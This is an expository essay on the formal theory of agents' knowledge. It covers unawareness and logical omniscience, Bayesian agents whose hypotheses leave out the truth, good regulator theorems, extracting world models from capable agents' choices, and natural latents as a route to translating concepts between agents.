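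The chemist's possibilities can now lie in a poorer space than the true state. When the sample is D12, the only state she considers possible is D. The definition of knowledge stays the same. D lies inside "diamond", so she knows that the sample is diamond. D doesn't lie inside "carbon-14", so she doesn't know that it is carbon-14. "She doesn't know that it is carbon-14" is true in D12, where the question makes sense, but not in D, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know. Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness this way. The table adds a laboratory that can measure isotopes.

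| Agent, when the sample is D12 | States it considers possible | Is the sample diamond? | Is it carbon-14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | D12 | Knows that it is | Knows that it isn't |
| Sorting machine | D12, D14 | Knows that it is | Knows that it doesn't know |
| Chemist in 1800 | D | Knows that it is | Is unaware of the question |

The impossibility proof fails here because "she doesn't know that she is unaware of carbon-14" is no longer true in every state, only in those whose vocabulary includes isotopes, and D isn't one of them. Heifetz and colleagues prove that all three requirements hold, along with most of the usual properties of knowledge. The exception is negative introspection, which holds only for events the agent is aware of.

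*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) develops a logic that drops the second assumption. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, William III of England could consider whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war with France" is true in exactly the same states as "England can avoid war with France, and it either can or can't avoid nuclear war with France", but William could grasp only the first. The logic therefore gives each statement a topic as well as a set of states. An agent is ignorant of whether a statement is true if it doesn't grasp the statement's topic, or if it considers both answers possible.

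The repair with several spaces seems more informative for studying ontologies, because it specifies the states as the agent distinguishes them. It can also describe agents with different concepts. Heifetz and colleagues imagine a firm that is ordinarily worth 100 Taler and could face a lawsuit or benefit from an innovation. Of these two possibilities, the owner has thought only of the lawsuit and a potential buyer only of the innovation. At a price of 100, the owner therefore sees only a reason to sell and the buyer only a reason to buy. In standard models, rational people don't trade on such differences of opinion, because each would treat the other's eagerness as evidence about the value of what they're trading.

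Aumann's theorem covers a similar case, in which two people start with the same probabilities and differ only in their information. If their present probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on), those probabilities are equal. In his example, two people initially think every bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, while the other sees tails and gives it 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. The buyer can't work out what the owner knows from the owner's price, because the possibility that explains it isn't among the states the buyer considers.

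### Knowing every consequence

The repaired model still gives the chemist too much knowledge, a problem called logical omniscience. She knows everything that follows from what she knows, as long as she has the vocabulary for it, because if her possibilities lie inside an event, they also lie inside every larger event. In the four-state model, which has 16 events, the sorting machine knows four of them when the sample is diamond: "diamond", "diamond or carbon-12", "diamond or carbon-14" and Ω. This is harmless with so few states. But mathematical truths hold in every state, so each of them is also the event Ω, and the standard model implies that the machine knows the product of 384,384 and 20,201, along with every theorem anyone could state about the numbers.

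*A Model for Knowledge* explains the difficulty with a puzzle about children. Suppose exactly two children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but her own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, and asks if anyone knows whether her own forehead is muddy. They all say no. When he asks again, both muddy children can say yes. Each sees just one muddy child, and if that child were the only one, she would have seen no mud on the others and said yes the first time. On the standard model, a child who has all this information knows the answer, even if she is slow and never works it out.

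The slow child has the concepts of mud and foreheads and can understand the question, but she hasn't done the calculation. Her problem is therefore different from unawareness, though both come from assuming that knowledge depends only on sets of states. Under that assumption, anyone who knows a trivial theorem also knows a hard one, because both are true in the same states.

The textbook's response is to read "knows" as "has information from which it follows". This reading is right for some purposes, but it describes what an ideal reasoner could extract from an agent's information. The same idealisation is why Flint's mutual information doesn't account for the computation required. Hintikka recognised the gap between the logic and ordinary usage in 1962. He suggested that someone who knows the axioms of a theory but denies one of its distant consequences holds an "indefensible" position rather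 than an inconsistent one. Critics objected that this treats a limit of the person's abilities as a fault in the statement. In the 1970s Hintikka added "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that the agent hasn't detected. A slow child who hasn't finished reasoning would still be considering such a world. Jago (2006) argues in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that both of Hintikka's responses fail.

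Another approach, awareness logic, separates implicit from explicit knowledge. An agent knows a statement implicitly if the statement is true in every state the agent considers possible, and explicitly if the agent is also aware of it. An agent can therefore know a statement explicitly without explicitly knowing its consequences, because it may be unaware of them. *Unawareness of Theorems* takes a similar approach, using several state spaces to model agents who are rational except that they have missed some theorem. These approaches allow for agents who aren't omniscient, but they mostly leave the modeller to decide which consequences an agent has missed. A measure such as usable information, which starts from the computations an agent can perform, comes closer to predicting which ones it will miss.

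### Hypotheses that leave out the truth

In the model with cells, whatever an agent knows is true, because the actual state always belongs to the agent's own cell. This holds only if the actual state is in Ω. Suppose someone gives the sorting machine a piece of moissanite, a crystal of silicon and carbon that also scratches glass. On the four-state model, the machine "knows" that the sample is diamond. The machine is working normally, but none of the four states includes a moissanite sample.

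For an agent that learns by updating probabilities, the corresponding assumption is realizability, meaning that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the agent can consider. Demski and Garrabrant state it as the condition that the agent's initial beliefs give the true environment a nonzero probability. The bent coin shows what can happen when this condition fails. If an agent considers only the biases 3/4 and 1/4, and starts by thinking them equally likely, its odds in favour of 3/4 are always 3^d to 1, where d is again the number of heads minus tails.

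Suppose the coin really lands heads 60% of the time. After 100 tosses we should expect about 60 heads and 40 tails, so d will be about 20, and the odds in favour of 3/4 will be about 3.5 billion to 1. The agent becomes practically certain of the wrong bias. Its predictions also get worse, because the probability of 1/2 it gave heads before the first toss was closer to 60% than the 75% it settles on.

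If the coin is fair, the agent never settles on either bias. In a long series of fair tosses, d keeps returning to zero and then moving away again, reaching larger values in both directions over time. When d is 6, the agent is 99.86% sure that the bias is 3/4, and when d is −6, it is equally sure that the bias is 1/4. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 96% chance that d is at least 6 in one direction or the other, which would make the agent at least 99.86% sure of a bias that the coin does not have. If the tossing continues for long enough, the agent will become just as confident of the other bias.

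Updating by Bayes' rule still has one guarantee, which Demski and Garrabrant explain by treating the hypotheses as experts. If errors are measured as surprise at each outcome, in bits, an agent that initially gives an expert a probability of π will never do worse than that expert by more than log₂(1/π) bits in total. With two experts at 1/2 each, the limit is one bit, however long the series of tosses. But both experts may be poor. On a fair coin, the expert that always predicts 3/4 loses an average of about 0.21 bits per toss compared with someone who knows the coin is fair, and the agent's errors accumulate at about the same rate. Demski and Garrabrant add that without realizability, an agent's probabilities may not match the actual frequencies, its estimates of latent variables may be bad, and it may misidentify what causes what.

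An agent that assumes a coin's probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4 cannot discover through updating alone that both are wrong, because Bayes' rule only compares its hypotheses with one another. If 6,000 of 10,000 tosses land heads, a statistician would reject 3/4, which predicts about 7,500 heads with a standard deviation of 43. The agent would treat the same tosses as overwhelming evidence for 3/4, because they are even less likely under 1/4. To discover its mistake, it would have to test its favoured hypothesis against the data directly and be prepared to conclude that none of its hypotheses is right.

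This agent might understand what a fair coin is but have ruled it out, or it might have no way to express the idea. Either way, it can't reach the truth by updating, however many tosses it sees. Including every bias from 0 to 1 in its model would solve the problem for both coins here, but not for a trick coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The agent would settle on a bias of 1/2 and keep expecting an unpredictable sequence, because its model has no variable for the previous toss.

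### Agents too small to contain the truth

One could keep adding hypotheses until nothing is left out. AIXI does roughly this, and by the guarantee about experts it predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing proofs that AIXI also acts well all assume realizability. They are more concerned that AIXI can contain every possible environment only because it is far bigger than any of them.

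An agent inside its world doesn't have this option. For example, a world of 10 bits, 3 of which are the agent's memory, has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, but the memory has only 2^3 = 8. If what the agent knows depends only on what is in its memory, it can have at most 8 cells, with an average of at least 128 states in each. Better sensors might change which states share a cell, but they can't raise this limit. A complete model would also have to include the agent, which, as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "can't fit inside its own head". A record of all 3 bits of its memory would fill the memory and leave no room for the other 7 bits or for working anything out.

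This argument rules out tracking the full state of the world, but an agent could still know the laws that govern it, which may be short. The rule for the Game of Life fits in a few lines, however large the grid. Demski and Garrabrant accept that a small agent might know the true physics and even the starting conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. Whether such a model counts as containing the truth depends on one's definitions, but it won't support ordinary updating, which requires the exact probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation. An agent that can't calculate what a hypothesis predicts can't tell how far an observation should raise or lower its confidence in that hypothesis, so even a true hypothesis can be of little use.

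Realizability is harder to achieve when the world contains other agents. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player tries to predict the other by simulating it, the calculation never ends. Realizability may even be contradictory, since each player wants to do something that the other's model didn't predict. A theoretical device called a reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random exactly when a definite answer would produce a paradox. It allows agents to include one another, and themselves, among their hypotheses. But these agents need unlimited computing power, and they know all the consequences of their beliefs.

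In mathematics, logical omniscience and realizability become a single problem. No computable assignment of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, a result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. So if an agent that can be run starts with a computable assignment and updates on each theorem it proves, none of its hypotheses is correct. Demski and Garrabrant report that its beliefs fluctuate widely instead of approaching sensible estimates, much like those of the agent with the fair coin. They mention logical induction, a 2016 proposal by Garrabrant and others, as an early attempt to do better. It considers only bets based on what can be computed quickly, instead of requiring that no series of bets could ever exploit the agent.

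Bayesian updating also requires an agent to start with every hypothesis it might ever come to believe, because updating only shifts probability among existing hypotheses. An agent smaller than its world can't start that way. It will eventually have to consider a hypothesis it had given no probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how much confidence the new hypothesis should get.

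## Whether a capable agent must have a world model

An agent too small to hold a complete model of its world could use a simplified model, or it could try to manage without any model, as Brooks's robot Allen did. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seemed to rule out the second option, in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

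### The good regulator theorem

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the state of the system S and the regulator's output R together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that Z is as predictable as it can be. The argument has two steps:

1. In any given state, the best regulator always brings about the same outcome. If it sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall.
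2. If two outputs lead to the same outcome in some state, the regulator has no reason to alternate between them. A regulator without this unnecessary variation has exactly one output for each state.

R is then a function of S, which is all Conant and Ashby mean when they call the regulator a model of the system.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) writes that the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Suppose that closing an insulated shutter keeps a room at 20 °C in any weather. A regulator that always keeps the shutter closed counts as a model of the weather under the theorem, because a constant output is still a function of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state, S, so a device that copies S to its output could count too. Modelling normally involves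 reconstructing a system's variables or structure from limited information, but the theorem doesn't require a regulator to do this.

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. He gives the regulator observations X in place of S, and he replaces low entropy with high expected utility, the average value of the outcome on some scale of how good it is. The best choice then depends on X only through P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given the observations. An optimal regulator with no unnecessary variation therefore behaves as if it calculates P(S | X) and acts on the result. It need not do this calculation, because a lookup table from observations to outputs could behave the same way.

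The final version adds a memory. The regulator sees X, stores something M, and later receives further information Y, which determines what task it faces. It must then choose its output using only M and Y. Wentworth assumes that

- the regulator's choices maximise expected utility;
- information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it;
- M contains as little information as optimal choices allow; and
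- the possible tasks are varied enough that, whenever two observations lead to different probabilities for S, at least one task calls for different choices after them.

Under these conditions M must correspond one to one with P(S | X), so the regulator really does store the probabilities in some form.

The bent coin shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a bettor sees ten tosses and only then learns the odds for a bet on the eleventh. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, but the bettor never needs to remember more than d, the number of heads minus tails, which has 11 possible values. To always make the best bet, it needs at least 11 memory states if the odds could be anything, but only two if the odds will always be even, one for betting on heads and one for betting on tails. The theorem doesn't specify the encoding, so a bettor who might face any odds can store either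 d or a probability for the bias.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume that the agent is competent at many tasks, but not that its choices are perfect or its memory minimal. The environment has a finite number of states, and action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A world model is an estimate P̂ of these probabilities. The agent sees the current state, has at least two possible actions, and can get from any state to any other. Its goal and what has happened so far fully determine its choices.

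The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the robot's best possible strategy works 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

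The proof gives a procedure for estimating a probability P from the agent's either-or choices. Imagine a robot pushing a sticky door that opens with probability P on each push. An investigator tells the robot to either press a left button and then have the door open on at most k of its next ten pushes, or press a right button and then have it open on more than k. The investigator repeats this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At first "more than k" is easier, so a competent robot presses the right button. At some value of k it switches to the left button, and that value divided by ten is an estimate of P.

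If P = 0.7, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times and a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. A perfect robot therefore switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.5 only has to do half as well as the best possible robot, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which would give an estimate from 0.6 to 0.8. The investigator uses only the robot's first action each time and never has to watch it push the door.

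With more pushes the estimate improves. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with N attempts has a depth of 2N + 1. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 at n = 101, which allows 50 attempts, and at most about 0.0075 at n = 10,001. At n = 10,001, even an agent with δ = 0.9 would give an estimate within about 0.022 of P. An agent can therefore fail most long tasks and still have an accurate model, as long as it does at least a tenth as well as possible on each one. The bound is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error could be almost five times as large as P itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

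Goals that concern only the next step do not require such a model. To pursue one, an agent needs to know which action has the best chance of reaching the target, but not how good that chance is. In an environment where every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever those effects are. The choices of a purely myopic agent can't rule out such an environment. Richens and colleagues prove that these choices therefore place no limit on the probability of any outcome of an action.

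They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.171 with goals of depth 10. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 200. Increasing the depth from 200 to 600 did not reduce the error further, presumably because the procedure had already recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked when the average failure rate was low.

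Each of these agents had built an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that an investigator can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

An agent that chooses between the two buttons by tossing a fair coin has at least half the best achievable chance of success, whatever P is. A failure rate of 1/2 therefore reveals nothing about an agent that can choose at random. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that an investigator can still recover the probabilities from such agents if δ is below 1/2, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

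Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The investigator can ask the robot to choose between a run of successful pushes and a run of failed ones. If a perfect robot prefers three successes in a row to one failure, but prefers one failure to four successes in a row, then P³ ≥ 1 − P ≥ P⁴, so P lies between about 0.68 and 0.72. With goals of this form, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

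More surprisingly, the result holds when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if all the states look identical. The goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times without knowing that it is at the door. The robot only needs to know which of the two alternatives is more likely, so that it can make its first choice. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true states, because when everything looks the same, an agent can pursue those goals perfectly and know nothing about P. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might also undermine the result.

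*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals about observations. In each test, the agent bets yes or no on whether a given sequence of actions will produce observations of a certain kind. Suppose two histories call for opposite bets, each of which would win 75% of the time. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, its bets are the same too, and it wins only half of them on average. An agent that does well on average must therefore distinguish most such histories in its memory.

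These bets show which answer is more likely but, like bets at even odds, may not show how likely it is. Nayebi proves that even perfect betting doesn't in general determine the probabilities. To determine them, an experimenter can offer the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance.

Nayebi also considers agents that see the full state but perform well only on average. This assumption is more realistic than a limit on every failure, but the guarantee is weaker. The bound on the average error in the extracted probabilities exceeds the agent's average shortfall from the best possible performance, however deep the goals are. Under the assumption in Richens and colleagues' theorem, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. Nayebi stresses that all such results depend on the tests, because no theorem can show that an agent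 must make distinctions that its goals never test.

### Agents that cope with change

So far the environment's probabilities have stayed fixed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to adapt when those probabilities change. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and fever occurs in 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. A patient with a fever then has an 80% chance of having the disease. Now suppose a drug gives every patient a fever. If the disease causes fever, a fever is no longer evidence of it, and the chance returns to 50%. If fever causes the disease, the chance is still 80%. Both causal stories fit the original statistics, so a doctor who makes the right decisions both before and after the drug must have the right one.

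Richens and Everitt generalise this to an agent that makes the best decision after each of a large set of interventions, where the investigator knows which intervention has taken place. The investigator can use these decisions to reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's success. The method resembles the one with the door, since the investigator mixes interventions in different proportions and looks for the point where the decision switches. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

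The theorem covers problems with a single decision that doesn't affect the variables success depends on, so it applies to a doctor's diagnosis but generally not to a robot's movements. It also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average.

Adapting to such interventions requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. Transition probabilities are enough for planning in a fixed environment, but they generally don't show which of two variables at the same moment causes the other, as Richens and colleagues point out. Nayebi adds that they don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, if each of two buttons jams a machine half the time and pressing the first has just jammed it, the probabilities don't show whether pressing the second instead would also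 have jammed it.

An agent might also have to discover for itself that its environment has changed. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that if two environments call for incompatible actions in the same state, and a nearly optimal agent is likely to pass through that state in both, its memory there must differ between them. They illustrate this with ForkWorld, a corridor that forks into one arm going up and one going down. In half the episodes the controls for up and down are swapped. The agent can't tell from the corridor which version it is in, so it has to try an arm, see which way it moves and, if necessary, come back.

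Yamin and colleagues trained four kinds of agent that had to work this out for themselves. Two were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. The researchers then used a probe to predict from each trained agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, the probe was right only about half the time for every agent. The table gives its accuracy on later visits and the error rate of a decoder that used the same activity to predict the agent's next position from the fork. The baseline always predicts the most common next position.

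| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy, later visits | Decoder errors | Baseline errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Remembers a window of three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, sees positions and past actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

The agent without memory succeeded less than half the time, worse than if it had guessed an arm, because it often hesitated at the fork or went back down the corridor. A recurrent agent that received the answer directly also succeeded only 78% of the time, so the recurrent networks were probably just hard to train. The other recurrent agents' failures therefore don't show that their memories lacked the relevant information.

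In ForkWorld, the theorem requires an agent to remember only a single bit, which is much less than a world model. Yamin and colleagues use a second theorem to derive a model from memory. It assumes that the memory is also enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of additional goals about the next step. The conclusion depends mostly on that assumption, since predicting success at those goals amounts to predicting the next state.

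### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Researchers have built many simple machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) change what it means to have a model, which lets them prove that an observer can still interpret every successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

Consider a thermostat in a room that warms by 1 °C per minute when the heating is on and cools by 1 °C per minute when it is off. Every minute, the thermostat senses the temperature and turns the heating on at 19 °C, turns it off at 21 °C, or leaves it unchanged at 20 °C. Once it is running normally, only four combinations occur: on at 19 °C, on at 20 °C, off at 20 °C and off at 21 °C. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 °C whenever the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 °C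 whenever it is off.

These beliefs change the way a reasoner's beliefs should. While the heating is on, a room at 19 or 20 °C will next be at 20 or 21 °C. If the thermostat then senses 21 °C, it switches off, and its new beliefs include 21 °C as a possible temperature. If it senses 20 °C, it stays on and "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. This belief is vaguer than the evidence warrants but still true, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way.

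In general, let x be the agent's internal state and y the state of the environment. The observer chooses a set G of combinations (x, y) that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer then interprets the agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

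The proof is short. If the present combination is in R, the next one is too, so the environment's true state always remains among those the agent "believes" possible. Because R lies inside G, the agent also always "believes" that its goal is satisfied. Virgo and colleagues also prove the converse, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it this way. They work with environments that involve no chance and note that an extension to random ones isn't obvious.

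The theorem needs almost no assumptions because it allows a model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "beliefs" are the whole of R and never change. By contrast, a detective who rules out suspects one by one has beliefs that depend in detail on the evidence. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer contributes as much to the model as the system does. The observer also decides where the agent ends and what it is trying to do. As in Dennett's account, real patterns in the system's behaviour make an interpretation possible. But if a doorstop has a model, an engineer can't use the fact that every good regulator has one to work out how to build a regulator or what to look for inside it.

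### What an extracted model leaves open

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is harder to satisfy trivially. Sutter and colleagues used complicated mappings to match untrained networks to an algorithm, but the procedure with the either-or choices uses the same steps for every agent. The investigator supplies only a list of states and actions, so the probabilities must come from the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't apply to Allen or to a thermostat, because neither can take on a new goal, so it doesn't refute Brooks's claim that some sensible behaviour needs no central model. But it counts strongly against the idea that an agent could pursue a wide range of long-term goals without information about how its world works.

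However, the theorem shows only that the agent's choices determine the probabilities. A lookup table from goals and histories to actions would pass the test, although no part of it need stand for a probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that an agent uses its model, for example to plan, and that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what it knows. Their statement that a capable agent must have learned a model also goes further than the proof, which applies to a set of choices however it came about. If somebody filled the table at random and every entry happened to be good, an investigator could extract accurate probabilities from it, but the table would contain accurate information only by accident, which isn't enough for knowledge.

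The procedure can also miss what an agent knows. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly may fail at so many goals that its choices reveal little about the model. Examining the agent's internal activity might still uncover it.

A further limitation, which matters more for ontology, is that the investigator has to list the states before the procedure can begin and define every goal in terms of them. For a real agent the list will be a simplified description, because even 100 yes-or-no variables give 2^100 states, far too many to ask about. By choosing the description, the investigator also chooses the concepts in which the extracted model will be expressed. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model and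 that this model uses the investigator's states.

Suppose the investigator describes a room by the last few seconds of colours in a grid, and both the object robot and the patch robot are good at goals such as making red appear in the rightmost column. The procedure will extract nearly the same table of probabilities from both, and neither table will include balls, although the object robot represents them. If the investigator instead describes the room in terms of balls and sofas, and the patch robot can convert goals about balls into goals about colours, the table extracted from it will be about balls.

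## When the concepts of two agents can be translated

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks whose latent variables an extracted world model uses, and what internal structure two models must share if they make the same predictions. Perhaps each model's latent variables always translate into the other's, or perhaps an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that people cannot express.

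Translation is not always possible. In the two rival models of the bent coin, neither the copying model's variable m nor the bias b can be worked out from the other. So we need to ask which variables can be translated, and what two agents must already share before either can rely on the translation.

### Quine's problem

Quine gave the classic statement of the problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying a language unrelated to any she knows notices that its speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", the obvious translation, but also "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", since all three are in view at the same time. The linguist can't tell which is right by pointing and asking "gavagai?" She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to decide which local expression means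 "the same", and by changing that decision she can make a different translation of "gavagai" fit the same answers.

Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say and do, and still disagree with each other. *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) notes that he called the view he was attacking "the myth of a museum". On that view, meanings are exhibits and words are their labels, so changing languages only changes the labels.

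Scientific theories raise a similar problem. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, Quine (1975) imagines swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new text contradicts the old one, since it ascribes to electrons what the old one ascribed to molecules, yet it predicts the same observations. Quine counted the two texts as one theory in different words, because swapping the words back reconciles them. He was more interested in whether some theories could fit all the same observations and still not be reconcilable by any such reinterpretation.

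Alice's latent variable translates into Bob's if it is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of Alice's. Swapping "electron" and "molecule" is such a function, and it can be reversed. The two models of the coin are a small example of the kind of case that interested Quine, because no function connects b and m.

Wentworth and Lorell start from Quine's 1975 paper but point to evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to pick out one meaning from all the logically possible ones, so a baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. Separately trained neural networks also develop similar internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that would guarantee such agreement.

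### Natural latents

Suppose the towns of Easton and Weston each have a newspaper. Every morning both papers print whether the national team won its match, and each also prints whether its own town's club won. Let A be the national result, B the result of Easton's club and C the result of Weston's. Wins and losses are equally likely and the three results are independent, so A, B and C are fair bits. The observables are the two papers:

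X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C).

Alice and Bob each have a generative model of the papers, and they agree on the probability of every pair of editions. Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent variable Λ to explain everything that connects the two observables. They call this condition mediation:

p(x₁, x₂ | λ) = p(x₁ | λ) p(x₂ | λ).

Alice's latent variable, A, mediates because once she knows the national result, she learns nothing more about the Weston paper by reading the Easton one. B alone would not mediate, because someone who knew only the result of Easton's club could still learn the national result from one paper and use it to predict the other.

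The other condition is redundancy. A variable is redundant if each observable is enough to work it out:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

for some functions f₁ and f₂. A is redundant, since anyone who buys either paper learns the national result. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

Bob might use a different mediator, such as the whole Easton paper, (A, B). Once that is known, only C remains unknown in the Weston paper, and the Easton paper gives no information about C. But Bob's variable isn't redundant, because a reader of the Weston paper still lacks 1 bit of it.

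Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be the mediator and R the redundant variable. Once M is fixed at one of its values, the two papers are independent. Suppose R could still take either of two values, each with probability 1/2. An Easton reader works out R from one paper, and a Weston reader works it out from the other. Because the papers are independent, the readers would disagree half the time. But R is redundant, so they must always agree, which is a contradiction. Unequal probabilities lead to the same contradiction, so R can have only one value for each value of M, which means R is a function of M.

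Alice can therefore be certain that Bob's latent variable determines hers, even if she doesn't know what his variable is, as long as his mediates. If Bob uses (A, B), he gets her variable by ignoring B. If he numbers the four possible editions of the Easton paper from 1 to 4 and thinks only in those numbers, a rule still converts his numbers into national results. But Alice's variable isn't guaranteed to determine Bob's. She has no variable for Easton's club, so she can't express what Bob means by edition 3.

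Weaker conditions would not give Alice this certainty. Each observable is itself a mediator, so Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. For Alice's variable to be translatable whichever he chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy requires. If Alice used (A, B) and Bob used (A, C), they would share only A, and neither could fully express the other's variable.

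When both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable determines the other's. The labels can still differ. Bob's variable could be "the national team lost", which reverses the labels of Alice's A much as Quine's trick reverses two words. Natural latents also don't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because "a rabbit is in view" and "an undetached rabbit part is in view" are true in the same situations and so count as one variable. The theorem therefore removes the worry that two such agents might share no information to translate, but it doesn't settle which objects a word refers to. Wentworth and Lorell add that agents who want to talk would still have to discover which words stand for which natural latents.

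The theorem also explains why an engineer could find the ball behind the sofa in the patch robot's record. Let X₁ be what the camera shows to the left of the sofa and X₂ what it later shows to the right. Suppose the ball's colour and speed can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and nothing else connects X₁ and X₂. Colour and speed are then a natural latent. The patch robot keeps the recent colours of every patch, so its record contains X₁ and is therefore a mediator. By the theorem, the record must determine the ball's colour and speed. This guarantees that a conversion from the record to colour and speed exists, but the robot may be unable to carry it out.

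### When the conditions hold only roughly

Suppose that on another page each paper reports only whether it rained in its own town. Each town has a 50% chance of rain each day, and the two towns have the same weather on 90% of days. All four combinations occur, so the only thing a reader can always determine from either paper alone is a constant. A constant doesn't mediate between the two reports, because they remain correlated given it, so they have no exact natural latent.

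One can still ask how close a variable comes. The redundancy error for an observable Xᵢ is H(Λ | Xᵢ), the uncertainty about the latent variable that remains after reading Xᵢ. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the mutual information that the observables still share once Λ is known. If Λ is the Easton weather, a reader of the Weston paper is left with

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of uncertainty about it. If Λ is a constant, there is nothing to be uncertain about, but the mediation error is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A third candidate is a hidden bit for the weather in the region, which each town's weather matches, independently, about 94.7% of the time. Those figures also make the two towns agree on 90% of days.

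| Latent variable | Redundancy error, Easton | Redundancy error, Weston | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easton's weather | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Hidden regional weather | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

Choosing a latent variable with more entropy tends to reduce one kind of error and increase the other. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that, among latent variables with a given entropy, both errors are smallest for the one with the largest total mutual information with the individual observables. For these best variables, the choice of entropy sets the trade-off between the two errors.

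Wentworth and Lorell's theorem degrades gradually as these errors grow. If M has a mediation error of ε and R has a redundancy error of at most δ for each observable, then

H(R | M) ≤ ε + 2δ.

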